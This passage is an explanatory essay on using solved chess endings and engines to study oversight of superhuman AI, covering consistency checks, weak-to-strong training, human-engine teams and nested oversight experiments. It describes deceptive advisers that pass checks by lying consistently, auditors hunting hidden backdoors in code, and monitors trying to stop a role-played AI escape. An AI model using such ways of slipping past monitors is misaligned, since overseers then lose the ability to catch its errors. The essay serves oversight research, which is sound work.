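The tablebase also gives the number of moves the opponent needs to force mate after a mistake. An experimenter could therefore have an adviser recommend losing moves that allow mate in 5, 20 or 60 moves, and compare players who hear one adviser, hear two advisers debate, or watch the advisers play the line out. This would show how distant the mate has to be before each kind of help no longer lets players spot the bad advice. The results would not establish how well players judge advice in the middle of a game, where general principles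 matter more and nobody has the exact answers.

Language models can now automate such tests, though no one appears to have published a version of Deception Chess in which models play every role. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a similar setup in a maze. One model sees the whole maze and the shortest routes to the goal, and advises another that sees only its surroundings. The researchers label advice deceptive exactly when the recommended step is not on a shortest route. This is stricter than the definition of a mistake in chess, because it counts detours that still reach the goal, while a slow move that still wins is not a mistake.

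Advisers that can play chess and talk about it are also improving. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model called Queen. In games against eight engines, Queen rated more than 450 points above the general-purpose models tested with it. It was still weaker than Leela, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. This difficulty is a bigger obstacle for a helpful adviser justifying a good move than for a hostile one, which only has to make a bad move sound plausible.

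## Methods that work without the answers

A supervisor doesn't have exact answers for most chess positions. One method is to look for contradictions among a program's answers to related questions. Another is to train a strong model on a weaker model's fallible answers, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one. Researchers can use solved positions to measure how well each method works.

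### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Whoever wins, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. A test that finds errors in this way is a consistency check. Fluri and colleagues describe such tests with two statements, P about the questions and Q about the answers. They choose the statements so that whenever P is true of the questions, Q must be true of the correct answers. A program f is consistent if, for all questions,

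$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

In the example, P is the statement that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the statement that the first probability is no higher than the second.

For chess they use four checks, all simple enough for an amateur to follow:

- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the result, so the evaluation should stay the same.
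- **Board symmetry.** Without pawns or castling rights, no direction on the board is special. Rotating or reflecting the position should leave the evaluation unchanged.
- **Mirroring.** If White and Black exchange positions and the turn passes to the other colour, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the engine's own preferred move should barely change its evaluation. Small changes are acceptable, since uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

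Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela with 400 simulations per position. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games and generated 200,000 positions without pawns for the symmetry check. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
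|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

The symmetry check looks worst partly because the researchers tried seven transformations of each position and recorded the largest difference.

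Large contradictions were rare, but rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero because White could now play for mate. A supervisor with no chess skill could have caught this blunder by comparing the two estimates.

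### More search and better searching

Longer searches made Leela more consistent, but less than proportionally. With eight times as many simulations, the share of recommended moves that changed the evaluation by more than 0.05 fell threefold, from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share that changed it by more than 0.25 fell about sevenfold, from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find failures. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose evaluations changed most under a half-turn. It then swapped pieces between these boards, altered them slightly and repeated the process. Among 50,000 positions, random sampling found differences over 0.75 in about 0.01%, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08%. The researchers describe the gain as up to ninefold, but that figure can't be very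 precise, since 0.01% of 50,000 is only five positions. The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling did because it selected for large ones.

Programs of equal playing strength can differ in consistency. The researchers adjusted two versions of Stockfish to match Leela's strength, one with a neural network and one with an older, hand-written evaluation. Mirroring a position changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of positions for the neural version and 0.2% for the older one. The older version needed far more search to reach the same strength, and its advantage in consistency disappeared when it searched no more than the neural version. Stockfish's figures are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish scores a very likely win as a certain one.

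In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) found such checks less useful. They repeated an earlier study that had found many contradictions in Stockfish, and got the same result with the same shallow search of ten single moves. With deeper searches and positions from real games, the engine was much more consistent. They concluded that the method is "not yet an effective technique for finding faults of Stockfish". This is discouraging for supervising a strong engine in this way, but the result doesn't show whether the deeper searches removed the errors or only the contradictions.

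### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a program gives two equivalent positions the evaluations a and b, and their true value is v. Then

$$\max(|a - v|, |b - v|) \geq \frac{|a - b|}{2}$$

A difference of 0.5 between the two evaluations means that at least one is off by 0.25 or more. It doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

If an engine rates two equivalent boards differently, that doesn't prove it would play a bad move. It may underrate a winning position on one board and still find the winning move on both. Even if it chose different moves on the two boards, both might preserve the result.

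The opposite problem, wrong evaluations that pass the checks, is more serious for oversight. A program that called every position a draw would pass all four checks and be useless. Strong engines can be consistently wrong too. For example, when Stockfish wrongly evaluated a fortress as a White win, playing its recommended move would probably not have changed the evaluation. A hostile adviser could also pass by telling the same lie about equivalent positions.

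*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how consistency relates to accuracy in language models. The researchers tested six models of late 2025 on sets of 500 pairs of positions. Leaving aside rotations, the more consistent models were generally more accurate, and the two rankings differed only in the order of the top two, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when positions were reflected from left to right, the most consistent model was not the most accurate. Kimi K2 Turbo's evaluations changed by an average of only 0.95 pawns, the smallest change of any model, yet its evaluations of the original positions were nearly four pawns away from Stockfish's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about half as consistent on this test but more accurate. The averages leave out pairs that a model failed to answer or scored as a forced mate, and Kimi left 109 of the 500 unanswered. Accuracy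 was also measured against a short Stockfish search, not a tablebase.

All six models gave inconsistent evaluations when positions were rotated. At best, a model's evaluations were within three pawns of each other for 10.6% of the rotated pairs. In 818 cases, a model refused to evaluate a rotated position on the false grounds that one side had more than one king. These models had misread the written description of the board, so the contradictions are little evidence of how well they would have judged a position they had read correctly.

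Training a model to pass one consistency check may not help it pass another. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on forecasting questions. They told it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, so that the two probabilities would add up to 100%. Serious violations of that rule fell from 10.9% of question pairs to 2.9%. But violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on a check that used reworded questions, and from 58.8% to 68.6% on a rule linking conditional probabilities. Those two increases are small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the improvement had spread to the other checks.

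### Grading the checks with a tablebase

An experimenter can score a consistency check, like any other judge, by the share of an engine's real mistakes it catches. No one appears to have published this figure. Fluri and colleagues could not have calculated it from their own data, because their positions had too many pieces for the complete tablebases.

An experimenter could run the engine on small endings and on equivalent versions of each position, flag every position where the evaluations differ by more than some threshold, and use a tablebase to look up which of the engine's moves were mistakes. The tablebase would also show how often the engine's evaluation was badly wrong even though its move was right. Repeating this at several thresholds would show how many false alarms a supervisor must accept for each mistake caught.

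The symmetry check would probably flag many correct moves. If it flagged 0.09% of the queen-against-queen positions, as it did with Fluri and colleagues' positions without pawns, it would flag about 1,850. Even if those included all 36 mistakes that Leela made in the queen-against-queen positions with a small search, only about one flagged move in fifty would be wrong.

The check should also be compared with giving the engine a longer search. A position with pawns but no castling rights has four equivalent versions, since the experimenter can reflect it from left to right, exchange the colours, or do both. Searching all four with 400 simulations each takes as much computation as one search with 1,600. Across the six four-piece endings, that longer search cut Leela's mistakes from 714 to 89, a reduction of 88%. A check that flagged fewer than 88% of the mistakes would therefore be a poor use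 of computing time unless it caught the ones that survive a longer search, which only exact answers can show.

### Training a strong model on weak answers

The second method tries to get good play out of a strong model when the only available teacher is worse than the model. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to set a ceiling for comparison.

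Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 20%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 44%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap. A student that only imitates the supervisor recovers none of it. The researchers hoped for more because a large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so the labels would only have to specify the task.

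One of their three tests used chess puzzles from Lichess. Each model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the next move, which counted as correct only if it matched the recorded solution. The supervisors learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the students, and the researchers tested all the models on 5,000 more. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and across the whole study the largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

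When supervisor and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered almost nothing. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the opposite of the trend on ordinary language tasks. Some large students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. The models' original training data had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the large ones could already find many good moves, and the weak labels apparently did more harm than good.

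Because small gaps worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in steps. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. This recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with size where it had previously levelled off. The same procedure helped only a little on language tasks, and not at all in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. In a later version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) add that such a chain might suffer from "model collapse", in which models deteriorate as they learn from other models' output.

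### Deciding which weak answers to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) later found a better way to use a weak teacher on the same kind of puzzles. They trained a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers was right. Its input was the teacher's internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it finished writing its answer, rather than the chess position itself. The student then learned only from the answers predicted most likely to be right.

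One teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 6.9% of test puzzles, yet about 95% of the answers the filter kept were correct. The table gives the scores of the largest student in each of the two model families.

| | Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher's own score | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student, random weak answers | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student, trusted weak answers | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student, recorded solutions | 39.9% | 54.5% |

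The Qwen student did better with trusted answers than with the recorded solutions, while the OLMo student did much worse. Of all eight students, filtered training was significantly better than training on the recorded solutions for four, indistinguishable for one and worse for three.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the OLMo student recovered 76% of the possible improvement, but they count from the untrained student, which scored 0% in their set-up. By the measure of Burns and colleagues, which starts from the teacher's score, it recovered

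$$\frac{41.5 - 28.5}{54.5 - 28.5} = 50\%$$

The starting score of zero also suggests that some of the improvement came from learning how to write an answer. The Qwen student reached 38.1% by training on a random selection of answers from a teacher that was usually wrong, and those answers probably didn't teach it much chess.

Training through a chain of models, where each student becomes the teacher of a larger one, had helped in 2023. Here it helped much more with the filter, which removed bad labels along the way, than without it. With the filter, the final Qwen3-14B scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without the filter, the chain raised the score only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

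The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but that does not fully explain its success. Students trained on unfiltered answers to equally easy puzzles improved only at the smaller sizes.

The filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, which is an important limit on the method as a form of oversight. On other subjects, a filter trained on one set of questions still worked on another set in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed. For chess, the researchers tested it only on puzzles from the same collection. Researchers could instead train a filter on simple solved endings, then test whether it still recognises good answers in harder endings with more pieces.

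### Engine answers and exact answers

The puzzle solutions in these experiments come from engines, as is common, so the "correct" answers that define the ceiling are not exact. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains a language model to explain chess moves using positions analysed by Stockfish. For its puzzles, it runs the engine to a depth of 25 on training positions and 30 on test positions to make the test evaluations more precise. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accepts that engines do not provide ground truth but calls them "a sufficiently high-resolution ruler" for language models, whose errors often involve misunderstanding the board or the rules.

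Grading a model against an engine's moves is reasonable when the model still loses track of its pieces. It becomes a problem as the model approaches the engine's strength, because the model will lose marks for finding better moves than the engine's. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong and each puzzle accepts only one move, a perfect player would score 98%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues found signs of this even with weak models. They had Stockfish compare the recorded solutions with the trusted answers that the puzzle collection counted as wrong, and it rated many of the teacher's moves higher. When they replaced the teacher's answers with the recorded ones on the same puzzles, which changed 4.7% of the labels, all four students did slightly worse. The largest student fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The differences are small, so most of the filter's advantage came from choosing good puzzles, not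 from correcting bad solutions. Stockfish can also be wrong when it compares engine answers.

Solved endings would remove the need for a referee. An experimenter could train one copy of a strong model on a weak model's moves, another on an engine's and a third on the tablebase's, then test all three on new positions, counting any move that preserves the solved result as correct. This would show how much the engine's errors harm the play of a model trained on its moves, and whether that model can become more reliable than the engine. The test positions would have to include endings not used in training as well as those that were, because a model can do well in a familiar ending without having learned anything that applies to others.

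The exact error counts also show that a student with a high recovery rate may still make many more mistakes than the ceiling. If Leela's weak and strong networks without search were the supervisor and the ceiling, a student that recovered 99% of the gap in queen against queen would make about 4,800 mistakes, 56% more than the ceiling.

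## What human-computer teams add

In centaur chess, a person teams up with one or more engines and makes the final decision on every move. If such a team beats the same engines playing alone, the person may be improving on the moves of a much stronger player, as an overseer of a superhuman system would have to do.

Garry Kasparov introduced chess between human-computer teams in León, Spain, in 1998, calling it "advanced chess". He and Veselin Topalov played six games, both using computers, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and he thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. The match suggested that engines narrow the gap between players. It couldn't show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone, because neither player faced an unassisted engine.

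The freestyle tournaments were a better test, because anyone could enter with any combination of people and machines, including an engine with no operator. *The Rise and Fall* counts eight of them between 2005 and 2008, with €132,000 in prizes. In the first, three of the four finalists were teams led by grandmasters with powerful hardware. The fourth team, ZackS, won using three ordinary computers. Its members, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Without help, Cramton's expected score against a grandmaster rated 2500 would have been about 0.01 per game.

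Part of the human's job was to choose between engines when they disagreed. As *Playing Chess With the Devil* explains, a person could also play an engine's suggestion forward and let the engine search again from the new position, which takes patience more than chess skill. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) cites accounts that the best teams also looked for moves that fitted their own plan.

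Time was short, so a team that wanted a long search in one position had to save time in others. The fastest events gave each side an hour plus 15 seconds per move, or about a minute and three-quarters per move in a forty-move game.

### What the moves show

Regan and colleagues tested whether the teams played better moves, using 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments and 84 games between leading engines of the same period. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 legal moves in each position. A statistical model used these evaluations to predict how often a player of any given rating would choose each move, and the researchers looked for the rating whose predictions best matched the moves played.

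| Players | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams' lead of 121 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.67 per game. But the engines' games were much longer, and excluding moves after move 60 reduces the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of 0.58. Chance would not easily explain even this smaller lead. Because the engines of 2013 were so close to the earlier teams, the researchers concluded that the difference "does not survive to today".

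The human members clearly influenced the games and were not just copying an engine. By the model's estimate, a player rated 2500 would choose Rybka's top move in 54.5% of the teams' positions but only 50.0% of the engines'. The teams had steered towards positions with fewer reasonable moves, as people do when they play without computers. This change of style did not necessarily improve their play.

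The higher ratings may not be entirely due to the people in these teams either. Each comparison engine ran on a single processor core, while a team could use several computers, though the engines had more time per game. Many teams had also used earlier versions of Rybka, which may have biased Rybka 3's assessment in their favor.

Regan therefore repeated the comparison with Stockfish 4 in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using all eight tournaments. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places against engines of their own time when ranked by how often they played Stockfish's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by average error. The first ranking probably overstates the teams' strength, because the preferred move is easier to find when there are few reasonable alternatives.

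Comparing ordinary human games with games between engines shows what the engines contributed. In 726,120 positions from human tournaments between 2010 and 2012, players scored two to three percentage points less when it was their turn than when it was their opponent's turn in an equally good position. Regan and colleagues attribute this to blunders, since the player to move has the first chance to make one. The effect disappeared in games between engines.

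### Did the human contribution survive?

In a preliminary analysis of a 2014 freestyle event, Regan and colleagues found that the human team members still made the games more forcing but no longer seemed to raise the quality of play above that of the engines alone.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. The figures below for the first 32 world championship finals come from the CCLA, an American correspondence league. Those for the 33rd come from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

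| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43.3% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 92.6% |

The last two rows make decisive games look more common than they were. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 games, but 116 of the 120 games among the other sixteen players were draws, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The 33rd final had ten wins, all because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all draws (Tani 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

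Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, maintains that people still matter. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), he denies that the best computers simply prevailed, and describes the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his games as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. The engines of the time recommended castling and reaching an ending a pawn ahead, which Black could draw by blockading the dark squares. Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and reached a different ending, which he won. The engines could not calculate that far ahead. Their mistake resembles the way engines misjudge fortresses.

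But this win came before neural-network engines, which Edwards says changed everything. His example from the world final is a plan to lure a black pawn down the board, move by move. The plan began well, but the next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, and the game ended in a draw. He won only two games in the event, one through a clerical error.

Sceptics think the human now just operates the engine. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) attributed the draws to "17 SF versions playing", meaning 17 copies of Stockfish. Another contributor, Uri Blass, would not have been surprised if the only win came from a miscopied move. Blass still expected some moves to differ from Stockfish's, because many other moves also draw. If so, a person can repeatedly depart from the engine without changing the result.

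For current engines, the sceptics have the better case, but the draws alone can't prove it. Both sides in these games include a person, so equal contributions would cancel out. A person's contribution also can't show in the results if the engines would hold the draw without it. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98% in many correspondence events and describes a tournament that tries to separate the players by scoring a draw 3–1 instead of 2–2 if one side has more material at the end.

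The choice of opening matters too. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that only 47% of games were draws in an engine championship final where the organisers chose the openings. Using such openings in a match between a human-computer team and the same engines on equal hardware would give much better evidence about what the person adds.

### A few moves at the right time

A person who can't improve most of an engine's moves might still improve a few important ones. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the value of such improvements in a study of cheating. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other, and Stockfish at its top setting of 3190 could replace a limited number of White's moves. Without help, White's average score over a million games was 0.515.

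| Moves replaced, at most | Chosen at random | Chosen by size of gain | Chosen by comparing with later chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

One strong move at a random moment made no measurable difference, but one well-timed strong move helped more than five at random moments. By the rating formula, White would expect to score 0.705 with a rating lead of about 150 points and 0.822 with a lead of about 265.

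In the simpler method, the strong engine estimated before each move how much its own choice would add to White's expected score. It stepped in as soon as the gain reached 0.205. The better method also estimated the largest gain that was likely to come up later. It stepped in when

$$U(s) \geq V(s) + \theta$$

Here U(s) is the gain from a strong move in the current position s, V(s) is the expected gain from waiting for the best later opportunity, and θ is a margin that Keren set by trial.

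The gains would be smaller for people, who are worse at converting an advantage. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated about 1500 and suggests subtracting 0.08, which leaves about 0.63 for one well-timed move.

This suggests that supervisors should concentrate their limited checks on moves where an error would change the result. Suppose an engine makes one decisive mistake in a forty-move game and a supervisor has time to examine two moves. Two random checks would include the mistake 5% of the time. If warning signs narrowed the search to eight moves that included the mistake, the chance would be 25%. Possible signs include disagreement between engines and an evaluation that falls after the engine plays its preferred move.

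A supervisor with several checks left can also use them more freely. When three replacements were available, Keren's simpler method worked best with thresholds of 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the last.

This experiment differs greatly from oversight, though. Keren's helper was far stronger than the player, and it intervened selectively, but only after examining every position. A supervisor weaker than the engine can't calculate U(s) and has to rely on rougher signs. The engine also makes far fewer mistakes than a player rated 1500, so many games will contain nothing worth changing.

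### Simulated teams

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) studied how well different managers could choose between two players. The players were Maia, a network trained to imitate human moves, at a strength of about 1900, and Leela without search. When the two agreed, the team played their move. When they disagreed, a manager picked which move to play. Each team's score came from 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish.

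With two players of similar strength, the results were:

| Who chose | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.501 |
| A network trained to choose between the two | 0.544 |
| An "oracle" that simulated how the game would continue | 0.799 |

Stockfish with a deep search would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent if it had played its own moves. As a manager it added little, partly because it could only choose between two moves, and both could be bad. Shoresh and Loewenstein also suggest that it evaluated each move as though it would play the rest of the game itself. It could therefore choose a move that was strong in theory but led to a position its team couldn't play well.

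The trained network did better without seeing the proposed moves. It saw only the position and learned which player tended to do better in similar positions. The researchers found no simple rule behind its choices. Traditional features such as pawn structure and the number of legal moves had little effect individually, and a weighted sum of them led the manager to choose the same player every time. A person who follows a rule of thumb such as "trust the engine on tactics and yourself on strategy" may do no better.

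The manager did seem to need some knowledge of chess. The network paid more attention to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. An earlier study by Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues, which Shoresh and Loewenstein discuss, found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments, and concluded that centaur players need different skills. Both findings can be right if a manager needs some knowledge of the game but gains little from knowing more.

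The researchers also replaced Leela with stronger versions while keeping Maia the same, and the result was more serious for oversight. With a moderate gap in strength, both Stockfish and the trained network still made the team better than Leela alone, but with larger gaps neither did. The oracle still produced large gains, which depended on a small number of important decisions. But it also had access to the opponent's exact replies, so some of its gains came from exploiting that opponent and do not show that the weaker player's moves were objectively better.

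### Engines that suit a weaker partner

Another approach is to adapt the engine to a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a game where a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of a team will play. The weak members were copies of Maia that imitated players rated 1100. The paper's best engine looked two single moves ahead and allowed for a weak player making either of them.

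This engine's team scored 66.5% against a team led by a small version of Leela, although the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The engine's moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner, an improvement four times as large as the engine's extra loss.

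Some of the benefit came from leaving the engine's partner in easier positions, and some came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. The traps have nothing to do with being understood, so the result does not prove that the engine had become more understandable. The engine also depended on a good model of its partner. With imitations of 23 individual players, its median score was 53.3%.

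In another version, called hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak partner chooses the move. The team gained four to six percentage points of winning probability when this led the partner to switch to the engine's own move, but lost one or two when the partner had to change its move and still didn't find the engine's. Limited advice can make a weak player's move worse, although the gains were larger overall.

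These experiments used imitation players, and the evidence from real people is less encouraging. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions, as supervising chess does.

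### Marking each override

A team's score doesn't show whether its human member was useful. If the engine is superhuman and the person accepts every move, the team will play superhuman chess whether the person checked each move carefully or didn't check any.

Solved positions would let an experimenter find out by marking both the engine's recommendation and the move the person played instead. An override can correct a mistake, spoil a correct move, exchange one correct move for another, or exchange one mistake for another. If the engine alone would make E mistakes, and the person corrects C of them and spoils S correct moves, the team makes

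$$E - C + S$$

mistakes. Three invented teams show why the total is not enough. Each faces the same 10,000 positions, in which the engine is wrong 100 times.

| Human member | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Correct moves spoiled | Team's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides often | 500 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Overrides selectively | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

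The first two teams have the same score, but the second person corrected 60 mistakes and would be a valuable supervisor if they could learn when not to override the engine. Counting overrides would not reveal this either, because 380 of that person's 500 overrides did not change the number of mistakes.

If the engine makes no mistakes during the test, even this record can't distinguish a careful supervisor from an absent one. The experimenter would again have to plant mistakes, and would still be assuming that the engine is honest.

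The person may also help before the engine makes its final recommendation, for example by telling it to search a neglected line. The record would then contain no override, because the person and the engine would agree by the end. To measure this help, the experimenter could save the engine's first choice and also run the engine without guidance for the same total time. For a team with several engines, the comparison should include an automatic rule for choosing among them, because the benefit may come from having several engines and not from the person.

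Researchers could start with the old freestyle games. Regan and colleagues had 3,226 of them, all played before complete seven-piece tablebases existed. Researchers could now check every move the teams made with seven pieces on the board against those tablebases to learn how often the teams went wrong. To find where the humans overrode their engines, they would also have to reconstruct what the engines had recommended by running the same versions for about as long as the players had.

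## Which findings carry over to the oversight of AI systems

A finding from chess applies elsewhere only if its cause is present there too. Researchers have now run enough experiments in which language models oversee one another to test whether several findings from solved positions carry over.

### Being the best without being right

Engines that no human can beat still make mistakes in small endgames. They can do both because a rating measures success against other players, who don't exploit every error. A system in another field could likewise outperform everyone it is compared with and still often be wrong.

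*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of hard logic puzzles, while a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Anyone who accepted all of the stronger model's answers would still have been wrong on three puzzles in eight.

Ability can also be uneven, as when an engine misjudges a fortress. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

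The finding does not apply to tasks simple enough to master. Engels and colleagues tested language models on a solved game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can win whatever the opponent adds, by moving to the next number in that series on each turn until reaching 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. The programs improved with the models' general ability but stopped improving once the models had found this strategy, because a program that follows it makes no mistakes.

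### The task and the judge

In the chess data, the position predicted mistakes far better than the player's rating did. This is partly because the positions ranged from trivial to baffling, while nearly all the players knew the game well. Skill would have mattered more in a study that included people who had just learned the rules.

Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight. In each, a language model acts as the overseer and another tries to get past it:

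- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** an auditor looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story.

The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as adversary. They compared both ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

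| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Adversary's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column is for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, until the chain has covered the whole gap in general ability. Every step has to succeed. If the overseer at step j has rating $O_j$ and the adversary has rating $A_j$, the chance that all n steps succeed is

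$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(A_j - O_j)/400}}$$

Splitting oversight into more steps can raise or lower the chance of success. Suppose an overseer has an even chance against a system 400 points ahead of it in general ability, and both sides' ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Using four steps lowers this to 52%, because there are more chances to fail. In a game that gives the overseer no such advantage, a single step would succeed only 9% of the time, and splitting it in two would lower that to 6%.

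At the same gap in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight varies more than fivefold between the four games, which supports the view that the task matters a great deal. The judge's skill also seems to matter, because the more capable models were clearly better overseers in Mafia, Debate and Wargames.

The rates are uncertain. Engels and colleagues calculated them from lines fitted to the results. In their Backdoor Code games, even the strongest adversaries did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate for successful oversight therefore seems to depend on extending the lines to untested systems. Wargames also lacks ground truth, since another language model generates the story and determines whether the AI system escaped.

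### Correct answers that look wrong

An adviser cannot replace the baffling king move to e6 with a clearer one, because every other move gives up the win.

A language model often has more freedom because it can usually write a correct program or argument in many ways, and developers can train it to prefer the clear ones. Elasky and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others trained models to write solutions that a small model could check. They also cite a less encouraging 2022 result from William Saunders and others, who found that larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but were also better critics.

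The chess finding is therefore most likely to apply when an AI system has to recommend one action from a short list for reasons that lie far in the future. It is less of a problem when the system can rewrite its work until someone understands it.

### When errors are rare

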